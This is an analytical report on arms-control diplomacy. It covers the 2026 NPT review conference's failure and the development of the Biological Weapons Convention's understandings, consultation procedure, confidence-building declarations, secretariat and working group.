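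Viet spent the last day, 22 May, rewording the text and moving paragraphs around, but by about 4:30 p.m. he had concluded that nothing would work. UNifeed's *UN / Nuclear Weapons Non-Proliferation* (2026) transcribes the briefing in which he explained his choice to reporters. He could present a text that "country A" would block, or adjust it slightly and have "country B" block it instead. He presented neither, and told the closing meeting that the conference was not in a position to agree.

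A president who tables a draft makes objectors state their opposition publicly. This pressure can be useful when one state stands alone, as Russia did in 2022. In 2026, however, Viet's choice of wording would have decided whether Washington or Tehran got the blame, and he said he wanted to stay neutral. Some delegations thanked him for not deepening the split. But no government had to answer formally for the outcome, and each could give its own version. The American delegate said Iran had held the members hostage, while Viet said there had been no consensus for anyone to block.

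### One dispute, or a text already emptied

The quarrel over Iran is the obvious explanation for the failure, and there is good evidence for it. Two of the most demanding governments at the conference, the United States and Russia, spoke favorably of the final draft. The United States told the closing meeting that it had been ready to accept the draft, and Russia called it a serious compromise and regretted that Viet had not put it forward. Viet called paragraph 15 "a very important reason" for the impasse, and Elbahtimy, who was there, thought agreement was within reach until the end.

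But Viet also said it would not be accurate to claim that members had agreed on everything else. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the Iran conflict as the primary cause but warns that the conference might have failed over something else. South Korea, for instance, deeply regretted the silence on North Korea, and several European states were unhappy about Zaporizhzhia. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) notes that many delegations criticised the draft in their closing remarks. But those remarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments could criticise the text without consequence once it had failed, and those that did would not necessarily have vetoed it.

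The rival account is that the five nuclear powers had already removed the commitments that mattered. Kimball says they methodically forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Kimball, Rauf and Reaching Critical Will all favour faster disarmament, which may colour their accounts, but the UN's press account lists many of the same losses. Viet said in June that the five had often been reluctant to accept proposals that most members supported, including on disarmament obligations, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026). Much of the cutting was done by 20 May, before the last day's deadlock over Iran.

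The nuclear powers respond that disarmament depends on security and that security had deteriorated. Britain and France argued that the main challenge to the treaty was proliferation. The five did not win every argument. The passage supporting the test-ban treaty survived, although the reference to a "norm" against testing, which Russia had called too abstract, disappeared.

Still, weak texts are normally easier to adopt, so the dispute over Iran better explains why the conference ended without a document. The nuclear powers' resistance explains why the draft would have done so little for disarmament, and it may also have contributed to the failure indirectly. Elbahtimy describes widespread indifference to the final draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, who had little reason to press Washington or Tehran to give way for a text they didn't much like.

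### Attempts to repair the process

Members had anticipated the problem. The 2022 conference could not agree on its main text but separately set up a working group on strengthening the review process, which met in Vienna in July 2023 and could not agree on recommendations. At the 2024 preparatory session, members let the chair's summary stand as a working paper, but Russia insisted on a footnote saying that it was not a consensus document, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). The chair of the 2025 session proposed a decision on reforming the process and revised it three days later, but members did not adopt it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026).

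Viet's changes in 2026 were more practical, and he could make most of them on his own authority. He wrote early drafts, enforced time limits on speeches, and had each main committee's chair also run its subsidiary body. He wanted the committees to negotiate over his text instead of restating national positions, but he received many amendments that did just that. All three committees finished on 15 May with purely procedural reports.

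On 18 May Viet opened the talks to observers and campaign groups, and members began going through the second revision in order in a plenary. After two full sessions they had not finished commenting on the preamble, the least contentious part. Elbahtimy's explanation is that working through a text in order prevents trades between issues, since a delegation can't offer a concession in paragraph 10 for a gain in paragraph 70. The next day Viet moved the talks into private.

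These methods probably brought the conference closer to agreement than it would otherwise have come. Even Rauf, who praised almost nothing else, admired how Viet ran it. But better management did not give any government a new reason to compromise. Bandarra (2026) likewise concludes in *No Consensus, Again* that the old political divisions prevailed over the new procedures.

The most promising reform in the draft was a plan to question the five nuclear powers about their national reports. Under the 20 May version, every review conference would have held one session with each of them, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions from other members in advance. The final draft limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the word "interactive" and moved them to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding outside organisations.

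Even this reduced version had some value, and at the closing meeting the United States, supported by Japan, proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. China objected that members could not pick out one part of a package, and Russia also rejected the idea. Chatham House reports that Iran opposed it too. Members therefore could not agree on even a procedural step, as they had in 2022.

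Another proposal, made by the Netherlands on behalf of about 30 mostly European states, was to hold the next review in 2030 with two preparatory sessions instead of three. The Netherlands also asked for a standing bureau of chairs and a rolling agenda, according to the transcript of the 21 May meeting (United Nations, 2026). Supporters said the changes would improve continuity and get the cycle back on schedule after the pandemic. Rauf, who helped draft the 1995 decision on the review process, saw the proposal as an attempt to change that decision without saying so and to leave less time for questioning the nuclear powers. Members did not agree to the proposal and kept three sessions.

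### What a failed review costs

A failed review has very little legal effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters on 22 May that the treaty's obligations remain, and so do inspections. The political commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 also still stand, as the last ones members agreed on.

The states that care most about disarmament arguably lost less from the failure of the 2026 conference than they would have lost by accepting its final draft. In 2010 members expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons, but the 2026 draft covered only "nuclear war". Had members adopted it, this narrower phrase would have become the newest agreed wording, and a nuclear power could have quoted it in later talks as the members' current view.

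The main effect of the failed reviews is delay. The next conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will separate one agreed document from the next. The 2026 decisions added no duties or powers to the regime. Members adopted a procedural report, set the dates of future meetings and settled how to pay for the conference. They also asked the disarmament office for information on how the five nuclear powers might divide their share of the cost next time.

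Before the conference some commentators argued that a final document is a poor measure of success, because its absence doesn't affect the treaty's daily operation. The treaty's history partly supports this view. Members failed to agree on a declaration in 1990 but made the treaty permanent five years later, and the IAEA's Board strengthened inspections without waiting for a review. A conference can also be useful as an occasion for groups of members to make statements without the consent of the whole membership. In 2026, 116 members joined a statement on disarmament education, and the United States, Britain and France endorsed work on detecting nuclear tests of any size.

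Elbahtimy calls this argument self-soothing. He replies that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' continued willingness to invest in it, as well as from its legal text. One failure could be bad luck, but three in a row suggest that members no longer agree on what the treaty is for. Viet went further and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The reply explains why reviews fail better than it predicts what will follow. Failed reviews are probably more a result of hostility among the major powers than a cause of it, and it is hard to identify any specific harm that followed from the failures of 2015 or 2022. The final document is indeed a crude measure of the treaty's health, but it is hard to avoid when judging whether reviews add anything to the treaty, because a review conference makes its collective commitments by adopting texts. Apparently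 for this reason, Nakamitsu was already considering on the evening the conference failed what members could do later in the year in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can create its own mandates.

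## Agreed readings and annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Even when NPT members fail to agree at a review conference, the treaty still has inspectors in Vienna and a board that can strengthen their powers. The BWC, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, has no inspectors and no organization of its own. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response.

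The text also contains no explicit ban on using biological weapons. In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons to deliver them. The negotiators left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and biological warfare, although many of its parties had reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

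Members have mostly tried to fill these gaps at their review conferences, where they agreed on how to interpret the existing articles and promised to send one another annual declarations about their biological work.

### What Article I covers

Article I of the convention restricts biological agents by purpose and quantity rather than by listing them, so a strain of anthrax that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory becomes unlawful in amounts that only a weapons programme would need. This makes the ban flexible, but a government could try to argue that a technique unknown in 1972 falls outside it.

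In the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1991), members acknowledged fears about genetic engineering and biotechnology and reaffirmed that Article I applies to all such developments. They also agreed that it covers every agent and toxin, natural or artificial, "whatever their origin or method of production". A state that builds a pathogen from synthetic DNA therefore cannot claim that the treaty bans only organisms found in nature. Members affirmed that Article III, which forbids transferring such weapons, covers any recipient, including groups below the level of a state.

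Members took longer to agree that the convention covers use. In 1991 they said they were determined to exclude the possibility of biological weapons ever being used, called the Geneva Protocol an essential complement to the convention, and stressed the importance of withdrawing all reservations to the protocol. At the next review, in 1996, Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use" to the convention's title and Article I. Members did not adopt it, but their final declaration stated that any use of biological agents or toxins for other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The reasoning is that nobody can use a biological weapon without first making, acquiring or keeping one.

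The understanding has clear advantages over the amendment. It needed no ratification, and members adopted it by consensus, so it did not divide states that had accepted the change from those that had not. An amendment might also have implied that use had been lawful until then. However, the understanding relies on the legalistic word "effectively", and a treaty that banned use in plain words would be easier to explain to a court or a general.

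These readings have lasted. Members adopted no final declaration at the 2001–2002 review, but nobody treated the earlier understandings as withdrawn, and later conferences repeated them. There are now so many that the BWC's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has compiled an overview of what it calls additional understandings. VERTIC's *Background documents*, a reading list from a London organization that works on treaty verification, links to the declarations themselves and warns that the overview is only a guide.

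But an agreed reading only settles what the treaty forbids, not whether anyone is breaking it. In the 1991 declaration, members recorded, without naming any country, that some governments had "grave doubt" about compliance in certain cases and that efforts since 1986 to resolve the matter had failed. One of the conference's 20 vice-presidents came from the Soviet Union, which was then running a huge secret biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme the following year.

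### A consultative meeting on demand

Article V requires members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, but it does not say how. The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 set out a procedure. Under the 1991 version, a member that wants a formal consultative meeting sends its request to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official papers (Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia). The depositaries must inform all members immediately and call an informal meeting within 30 days to discuss arrangements. The formal meeting must follow within 60 days of the request.

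The meeting may consider any problem connected with the convention, seek help from technical experts and start procedures at the United Nations. Participating states share the costs. Members also agreed in 1991 to give a "specific, timely response" to any allegation against them, and to cooperate fully if the UN Secretary-General investigates an alleged use of biological weapons.

This was a substantial addition to a vague article, because a single member can now force a meeting that no other member can block. Reaching a conclusion is harder, because the meeting has no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory. It also decides by the same rule as a review conference, which in practice means consensus, so the accused state takes part in deciding whether the accusation is true.

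Cuba was the first to use the procedure. It alleged that an American government aircraft had released a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only emitted smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Members met in Geneva in August 1997 and heard both sides, then asked the British chairman and his vice-chairs to look further into the evidence. They reported in December that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

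Russia made the second request in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was supporting a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this and described the laboratories as public health facilities. The members met in August and September but could not reach consensus on the allegations.

Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, the first time a BWC member had invoked Article VI. It proposed a commission to investigate, and the Council voted on the proposal in November 2022. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the Russian charges among several events that led BWC members to discuss verification again.

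In both cases the procedure worked as its members had designed it. The depositaries called a meeting within about two months, the accuser presented its case and the accused answered in front of other governments. That has some value when the alternative is an exchange of press statements, but neither meeting settled whether the accusation was true. The convention gives nobody the authority to collect samples, inspect records or question staff, and an agreed reading of Article V could not create that authority without the accused state's consent. The procedure is also open to abuse, because a government can use a formal meeting to publicise an allegation even without good evidence.

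### How members built the declarations

The annual declarations, or confidence-building measures (CBMs), were supposed to address suspicions before they became accusations. Members agreed on them at the 1986 review to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. In the briefing *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Feakes (2023), the head of the Implementation Support Unit, calls them the convention's only formal transparency tool.

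There were four measures in 1986. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) traces how they changed.

| Form | What a government reports | Agreed | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cover sheet for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" | 1991 | Still in use |
| A | High-security laboratories; from 1991 also national biological defence programmes | 1986 | Expanded 1991 |
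| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease or toxin poisoning | 1986 | Amended 1991 |
| C | Encouragement of open publication of research | 1986 | Still in use |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986 | Amended 1991, deleted 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 | Still in use |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 | Still in use |
| G | Vaccine production plants | 1991 | Still in use |

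The 1986 conference agreed only on an outline and left the details to a later meeting. Scientific and technical experts from 39 member states met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987, with a specialist from the World Health Organization available for technical questions. The experts settled which laboratories a government should list and when an outbreak counts as a departure from the normal pattern. They also wrote standard forms for three of the four measures and set the deadlines. The first returns were due by 15 October 1987, and from then on governments were to report on each calendar year by 15 April of the next. The UN said that its regular budget would not cover the work, but the members did not explicitly undertake to pay for it either.

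The 1991 review was the only one to expand the annual declarations significantly, from four measures to seven. The most sensitive additions covered biological defence and past programmes, because defensive research can closely resemble the early stages of weapons work. A new cover sheet also made it easier for small countries without high-security laboratories or vaccine plants to take part, since they could now do so by ticking boxes.

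Members made no changes in 1996. The unit suggests they may have been waiting for the Ad Hoc Group. This negotiation, begun after a special conference in 1994, was considering whether to make the declarations part of a stronger regime. The 2001–2002 review made no decision on confidence-building measures.

In 2006 members again failed to agree on new forms, but they did improve how returns were collected and distributed. Until then the UN's disarmament office had compiled the returns exactly as they arrived, in any of six languages, and delivered printed copies to members' diplomatic missions. The document typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. The office had no explicit authority to remind a government that a return was due or to ask why one was late. The 2006 conference told the new Implementation Support Unit to send reminders three months before the deadline and to put the returns on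 a secure website. It also asked each government to name an official responsible for preparing them, and 129 had done so by January 2022.

The 2011 conference revised the forms and dropped the form on contacts between scientists. Members have not changed the forms since, although governments submitted ten working papers on the subject between 2018 and 2020 and have continued to discuss it in the current working group. Members added much to the declarations in the first five years, when the Cold War was ending, but afterwards found it much easier to agree on websites and reminders than on what a government should disclose.

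### Who files a return

The participation figures up to 2021 come from the unit's history. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by Richard Guthrie, who follows BWC meetings for civil society groups. The latest figure comes from a secretariat presentation in August 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), an automatic transcript of a working group session.

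| Years | Returns received in each year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2022 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to mid-August | 102 |

The count for mid-August 2025 was 14 higher than at the same point a year earlier, and the secretariat expected a new record. The secretariat normally reports on participation to the members' annual meeting, but the December 2025 meeting could not agree on its programme of work or its rules of procedure and closed on the first of its three scheduled days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). The next meeting is due on 14 to 16 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2026).

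For most of this history, participation was poor. The number of annual returns more than doubled between 1989 and 1991, the year of the review that expanded the forms, and reached 52 in 1996, but fell to 35 in 2003. It took 34 years for half of the members to file in the same year, which happened in 2021, with 92 returns from 183 states. Returns then rose by 21 in three years, as much as they had in the 19 years after 1996, and the 2024 total of 113 represents about three-fifths of the membership.

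The figures are weak evidence that the review conferences increased participation. Guthrie attributes a small peak in 2016 to the attention that year's conference attracted, and participation dipped the year after, but the 2011 review had no such effect. The recovery had begun in 2004, before the unit existed. The 2006 reforms probably helped, since returns rose from 58 to 66 in the first year that the unit sent reminders, but participation then stayed between 63 and 73 until 2015.

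Practical help seems to explain more of the recent growth. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit held 55 training events on CBMs, which reached 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, and in the same period the number that met the April deadline rose from 39 to 67. The secretariat attributes much of this improvement to the outreach. It has an interest in doing so, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

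The totals need some caution because they count returns, not the amount of information in them. A cover sheet with every box ticked "nothing to declare" counts the same as a long account of a national biodefence programme. Members agreed in 2012 and 2013 to work on a step-by-step approach, in which a government can submit an incomplete return and improve it later without negative consequences. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP, 2023) explains that a newcomer might begin with only a summary of its legislation. This is a sensible way to bring in small administrations, but it means the rising total overstates how much members are telling one another.

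### Why a return proves little

The Soviet Union filed declarations every year from 1987, but they did not expose its weapons programme while it was running. The forms covered laboratories and outbreaks, and nobody had the right to check the answers. The 1991 review conference added a form on past programmes, which Russia used in 1992 to acknowledge some of the offensive work.

The secretariat's chief told members in 2025 that confidence-building measures (CBMs) were not designed to assess compliance and cannot be used for that purpose. Guthrie reports broad agreement that the CBM returns contain too little detail to assess compliance.

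Governments disagree on whether filing the annual declarations is obligatory or voluntary. In 1986 and 1991 they declared that members "are to implement" the confidence-building measures (CBMs), which sounds like a duty, but the added phrase "on the basis of mutual cooperation" weakens that impression. Later conferences urged or called on members to file. For a Johns Hopkins University study, *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people about the system, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. According to the study's preprint, both views had substantial support, including among delegations. Those who consider filing obligatory argue that because members adopted the measures by consensus, the measures have the same standing as decisions on financial contributions or future meetings. Those who consider it voluntary reply that the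 treaty does not mention CBMs and that no legally binding text requires them.

The second group is probably right about the law. When members agreed in 1991 that Article I covers artificial organisms, they were stating what the article means. By contrast, they adopted the CBM decisions "mindful of" Article V, but did not claim that its duty to consult and cooperate already required an annual declaration.

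Most returns are also closed to the public. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, excluding duplicates from a few states, and only 31 were public. In August 2025 the secretariat put the restricted share for that year at 65%. All members can read every return on a password-protected platform, so the restrictions mainly affect journalists, academics and campaign groups. Their lack of access matters more because nobody inside the system is studying the returns closely.

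It isn't clear that anybody analyses the annual declarations that governments submit under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to do so. It can publish only basic statistics, mostly taken from the cover sheets, and even those are unreliable because governments interpret "nothing new to declare" in different ways. The members could do the analysis themselves, but few appear to try. At a workshop on the declarations in late 2024, the unit asked about 60 national contact points, the officials who prepare them, whether they read those of other countries. Only 7% did so regularly, 34% sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. The unit warned that the sample might not be representative, but officials who attend such a workshop are presumably more interested in the declarations than most.

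Language differences also make the returns harder to use. Two-thirds of the 437 returns filed between 2017 and 2021 were in English and the rest were in the other five UN languages, with no budget for translation. Since March 2024, the platform has offered machine translation.

Shearer and colleagues conclude that confidence-building measures have had no meaningful effect on confidence in compliance, and they describe how the weaknesses reinforce one another. If few states file declarations and nobody analyses them, an overworked ministry has little reason to spend weeks preparing one, so participation stays low.

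The Russian accusation of 2022 supports this pessimistic view. Russia and the United States are among only nine members that filed in every year from 1987 to 2021. Thirty-five years of exchanged returns did not prevent the accusation or provide the information needed to refute it. Russia attributes this to a gap in the forms. It told the working group in 2025 that they do not cover military biomedical work that a state carries out on another country's territory, and it has proposed a new form for this. The gap is real, and filling it might be useful. But an extra form probably would not have satisfied Russia, since a government that suspects another of running a secret weapons programme will not believe its denials.

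### Habits at home and a base for later duties

Defenders of the system concede much of this but point to other benefits. Many of the delegates Shearer and colleagues interviewed said the return is useful to the government that prepares it. Officials have to find out which laboratories the country has, which ministry is responsible for them and what the law requires. In doing so, they contact colleagues they rarely talk to and find gaps in the legislation. Poorer countries also use the exercise to identify help they could request from other members. According to the interviews, the first return takes by far the most work and later ones are mostly updates, which suggests that a country that starts is likely to continue.

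The data support the argument that a core of members files routinely. Between 2017 and 2021, 101 states filed at least once and 65 filed every year. The secretariat reported in August 2025 that 63 had filed every year from 2020 to 2025. This core has not grown with the annual total, even allowing for regular participants that had not yet filed for 2025. The increase has come largely from newcomers and from states that file only in some years.

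Many states that filed a first return did not continue. The unit's tables show 19 states, among them Bolivia, Ethiopia, Jamaica and Sri Lanka, that filed a single return before 2017 and had filed no others by 2021. Eight more members filed for the first time between 2017 and 2021. Of the five that did so before 2021, El Salvador, the Maldives and Suriname were still taking part that year, while the Dominican Republic and Honduras had dropped out. Five cases are too few to settle whether recent newcomers are more likely to keep filing.

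The officials' inexperience and limited authority may be part of the reason. In the 2024 survey, 42% of the contact points had worked on CBMs for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or considerable assistance. In many countries they lack legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Where reporting depends on one junior official, it can stop when that person changes jobs. Funding is also uncertain, because voluntary contributions from a few governments pay for most of the training. The secretariat has warned that recent progress could be reversed if those contributions stopped.

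A second argument for the declarations is that they could become the basis for stronger measures. Switzerland told the working group in 2025 that if members ever negotiate verification, they should consider making some of the existing CBMs legally binding. Panama thought the returns could help in designing such a system, for example by serving as formal declarations or helping to guide on-site inspections. Russia and Iran value CBMs but insist they are no substitute for a binding verification agreement. Some of Shearer's interviewees likewise opposed making the returns compulsory except as part of a wider package.

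No CBM has become a legal duty in the nearly forty years since members agreed on the first four. The Ad Hoc Group considered making CBMs mandatory in the 1990s, but its negotiations collapsed in 2001. The declarations did contribute to one later addition, the secretariat that members created in 2006, because handling them was a large part of its first mandate.

The participation data moderately support the argument about habits but do not settle the argument about later duties. More than 100 governments can now produce a return, which weakens the practical objection that a compulsory declaration would be too much work for small states. The political objection remains, since a government with something to hide can file a voluntary return every year and still refuse an inspection. Guthrie also points to a trade-off in any stronger version, since simpler forms would attract more returns with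 less information in them, while more demanding forms might drive away the states that the unit has spent years persuading to take part.

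## How the Biological Weapons Convention gained a small secretariat and a working group

At the same 1991 review that expanded the annual declarations, BWC members began their only sustained attempt to add inspections to the convention. It failed after ten years. Members then settled for annual meetings, added a small secretariat in 2006, and in 2022 put verification back on their agenda by setting up a working group.

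### From a technical study to a draft protocol

In 1991 governments disagreed on whether anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons. A state can destroy a stock of bacteria before inspectors arrive and regrow it later from a small sample, and the fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons agents. Members postponed the political argument by asking a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures on scientific and technical grounds only. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite imagery, sampling and on-site inspection. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful.

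The experts had no authority to start a negotiation. But members had agreed in 1991 that a majority could call a special conference to consider the experts' report, so no single state could prevent its consideration. A majority called the conference, which met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

Progress was slow. In March 1997, two years after the talks began, delegations were still submitting ideas, and the report of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) lists 38 new working papers for that session. That summer they began negotiating a single draft. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, receive visits to check those declarations and accept investigations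 of suspected violations. A new international organization would have run the system.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets, and that further redrafting would not help. Several other governments also had objections but had still been negotiating.

The American decision ended the talks because the group worked by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that a number of delegations wanted to carry on without the United States and could have done so under a different rule. It is uncertain what they would have gained. A protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have had a serious gap, but other states could have tested the inspections on one another and let the United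 States join later.

### Annual meetings in place of a protocol

The next review conference opened in November 2001, the same autumn that letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. On the last day, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference's president suspended it for a year rather than let it collapse.

When members returned in November 2002, they agreed on very little. They decided to meet every year from 2003 to 2005, with a separate meeting of experts beforehand, to discuss five topics: national legislation, the security of dangerous pathogens, responses to alleged use, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. This was the first intersessional programme, a series of meetings held between review conferences under a mandate from the previous one. Delegates could exchange experience and promote common understandings,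 but they had no mandate to negotiate, and verification was not among the topics.

Members renewed the arrangement with new topics in 2006 and 2011. They could not agree on a programme at the 2016 review, so they passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates now cite this as a precedent for handling matters that a review fails to settle. The precedent is useful because members lost one year instead of five.

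The programme adopted in 2017 was still limited. According to a BWC Meeting of Experts document, one of the programme's expert meetings had a single day to cover national implementation, the quality of the annual declarations, other transparency measures, export controls and the role of international assistance. The experts could send only a factual report to the annual meeting, and both the experts and the annual meeting could reach conclusions only by consensus.

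The Ad Hoc Group last met in 2001, but members never formally ended its 1994 mandate. When they set up the new working group in 2022, they stated that it would not replace or change that mandate, in a decision reproduced in the BWC Working Group's draft report. States that want a binding protocol can therefore still argue that members are obliged to negotiate one.

### The Implementation Support Unit

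The most durable result of the 2006 review was the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). Until then the convention had no permanent staff, and UN officials organised its meetings as each came due. The unit began with three people in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. Members fund it through their contributions to the convention, and its mandate lasts only from one review to the next.

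The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) has grown slowly. It still had three staff in 2021, and the 2022 review conference added one post. The secretariat list for the December 2025 BWC Meeting of States Parties included five ISU officials and an intern, though they may not all hold permanent posts. The organisation that administers the chemical weapons treaty employs roughly 500 people. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the BWC's whole annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

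The unit prepares meetings, collects and distributes the annual declarations, helps member governments with legislation and with encouraging other countries to join, and matches requests for assistance with offers. It has no authority to inspect a laboratory, investigate an allegation, judge whether a member is complying or even analyse the declarations it collects.

Members may soon give the unit more work. Under a draft that the chair of the BWC Working Group circulated in October 2025, the unit would run a training programme on the declarations, keep a network of experts to help governments prepare them, and set up a platform for voluntary transparency exercises, such as visits that governments organise for one another. It would also compile factual information on the declarations in a way that might help members spot trends. This would be a small step towards analysis, though the draft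 is carefully worded to keep it within the unit's existing mandate.

Guthrie (2025) reports a complaint at the December 2025 session that the draft gave the unit extra duties without extra funds. Two months later, members provisionally agreed on a paragraph expanding the unit but left the staff numbers blank. Some delegations also wanted an explicit statement that a larger unit would not prejudge the creation of a full organization. Presumably they feared that other governments would treat the larger unit as a substitute.

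### The 2022 review and its seven topics

The ninth review opened in November 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, said delegates had had much less time than usual to prepare, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022). Russia had taken its allegations about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council only weeks before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that verification had been deadlocked for 20 years and that "no topic should be off the table", according to Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022).

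Members could not agree on an article-by-article assessment of how the treaty was working. They left it out and adopted the decisions for the next five years by themselves, much as they had in 2002. This time the decisions amounted to more. The conference created a Working Group on the strengthening of the convention, open to all members, and told it to develop specific measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

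- international cooperation and assistance under Article X, which promises members access to biology for peaceful purposes
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance under Article VII, which covers help for a member endangered by a violation
- organizational, institutional and financial arrangements.

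The breadth of the list helps explain why everyone accepted it. Many developing countries care most about access to technology, several Western governments wanted scientific advice, and Russia and Iran have long called for a binding instrument. Each could find its priority on the list. But the group decides by consensus, so a government unhappy about one topic can hold up the other six.

The conference gave the group 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. Members also decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X, and another to review new science and advise governments on it. Neither was set up in 2022. The Working Group must first recommend how to set them up, and a later conference must agree.

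Bencini said in August 2026 that members had come close to creating both mechanisms at the review conference itself but were not ready. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he also claimed that no other conference of this kind had ended in consensus since. He described the main achievement as breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock". That is fair as a description of the agenda, which had not included verification since 2001. Members had agreed to discuss it again, but they remained as divided as before on what it should involve.

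### What the two mechanisms would do

The draft would give the scientific mechanism two levels. A large Review Group of members' experts would meet in Geneva for four days each year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would prepare assessments, and members' regular contributions would cover its costs. Temporary working groups could take up particular questions at 60 days' notice, or less if their own members agreed.

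Delegations accept that these experts should serve as individuals and not as government representatives, but this is harder to guarantee in practice. If an expert drops out, for instance, a replacement chosen by the expert's government would look like a national delegate, so many delegations would rather have the mechanism's chair choose. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues for an independent subsidiary body that can bring in outside expertise when needed.

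In August 2026 delegates argued at length over how often the experts should report and to whom. Russia, Cuba and Iran objected to an American proposal for annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties, the members' yearly gathering. Britain replied that holding five annual reports until a review conference would seriously undermine their value, according to the transcript of the session's fourth meeting (United Nations). The next day a small group chaired by Pakistan found a compromise under which the Review Group would report to members every year and the review conference would receive a compilation of all five reports. The wording leaves open whether the annual meeting could act on the reports.

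The cooperation mechanism is organized similarly, with an Advisory Group of all members, a small Steering Group and a fund. Money is the main difficulty. India reminded the other delegations that they had first discussed paying for the fund from compulsory contributions and had moved to voluntary ones to get closer to consensus. South Africa said its financial rules make voluntary payments hard, while Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only voluntary contributions. The United States then objected to donations from non-members, a restriction that would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it probably would not contribute if the EU could not.

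Guthrie proposes judging this mechanism by whether it attracts money that would not otherwise have been available. If donors send existing funds through a new channel, he writes, the mechanism will be a paper exercise. He found it striking how rarely delegates raised this point during three years of talks.

Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the science and cooperation mechanisms follow the same order. This reflects the bargain behind the mechanisms, since some delegations insist that science and cooperation have equal prominence. The pairing gives each side a reason to support the other's mechanism, but a quarrel over European donations could also delay scientific advice about new pathogens.

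### The draft of August 2026

The Working Group missed its 2025 target. By the end of its December 2025 session, members had formally accepted about half of the chair's draft report. They moved a week of the planned August 2026 session to February, and by the end of the February session they had agreed, formally or informally, on about three-quarters of the text. That share reached 93.5% by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

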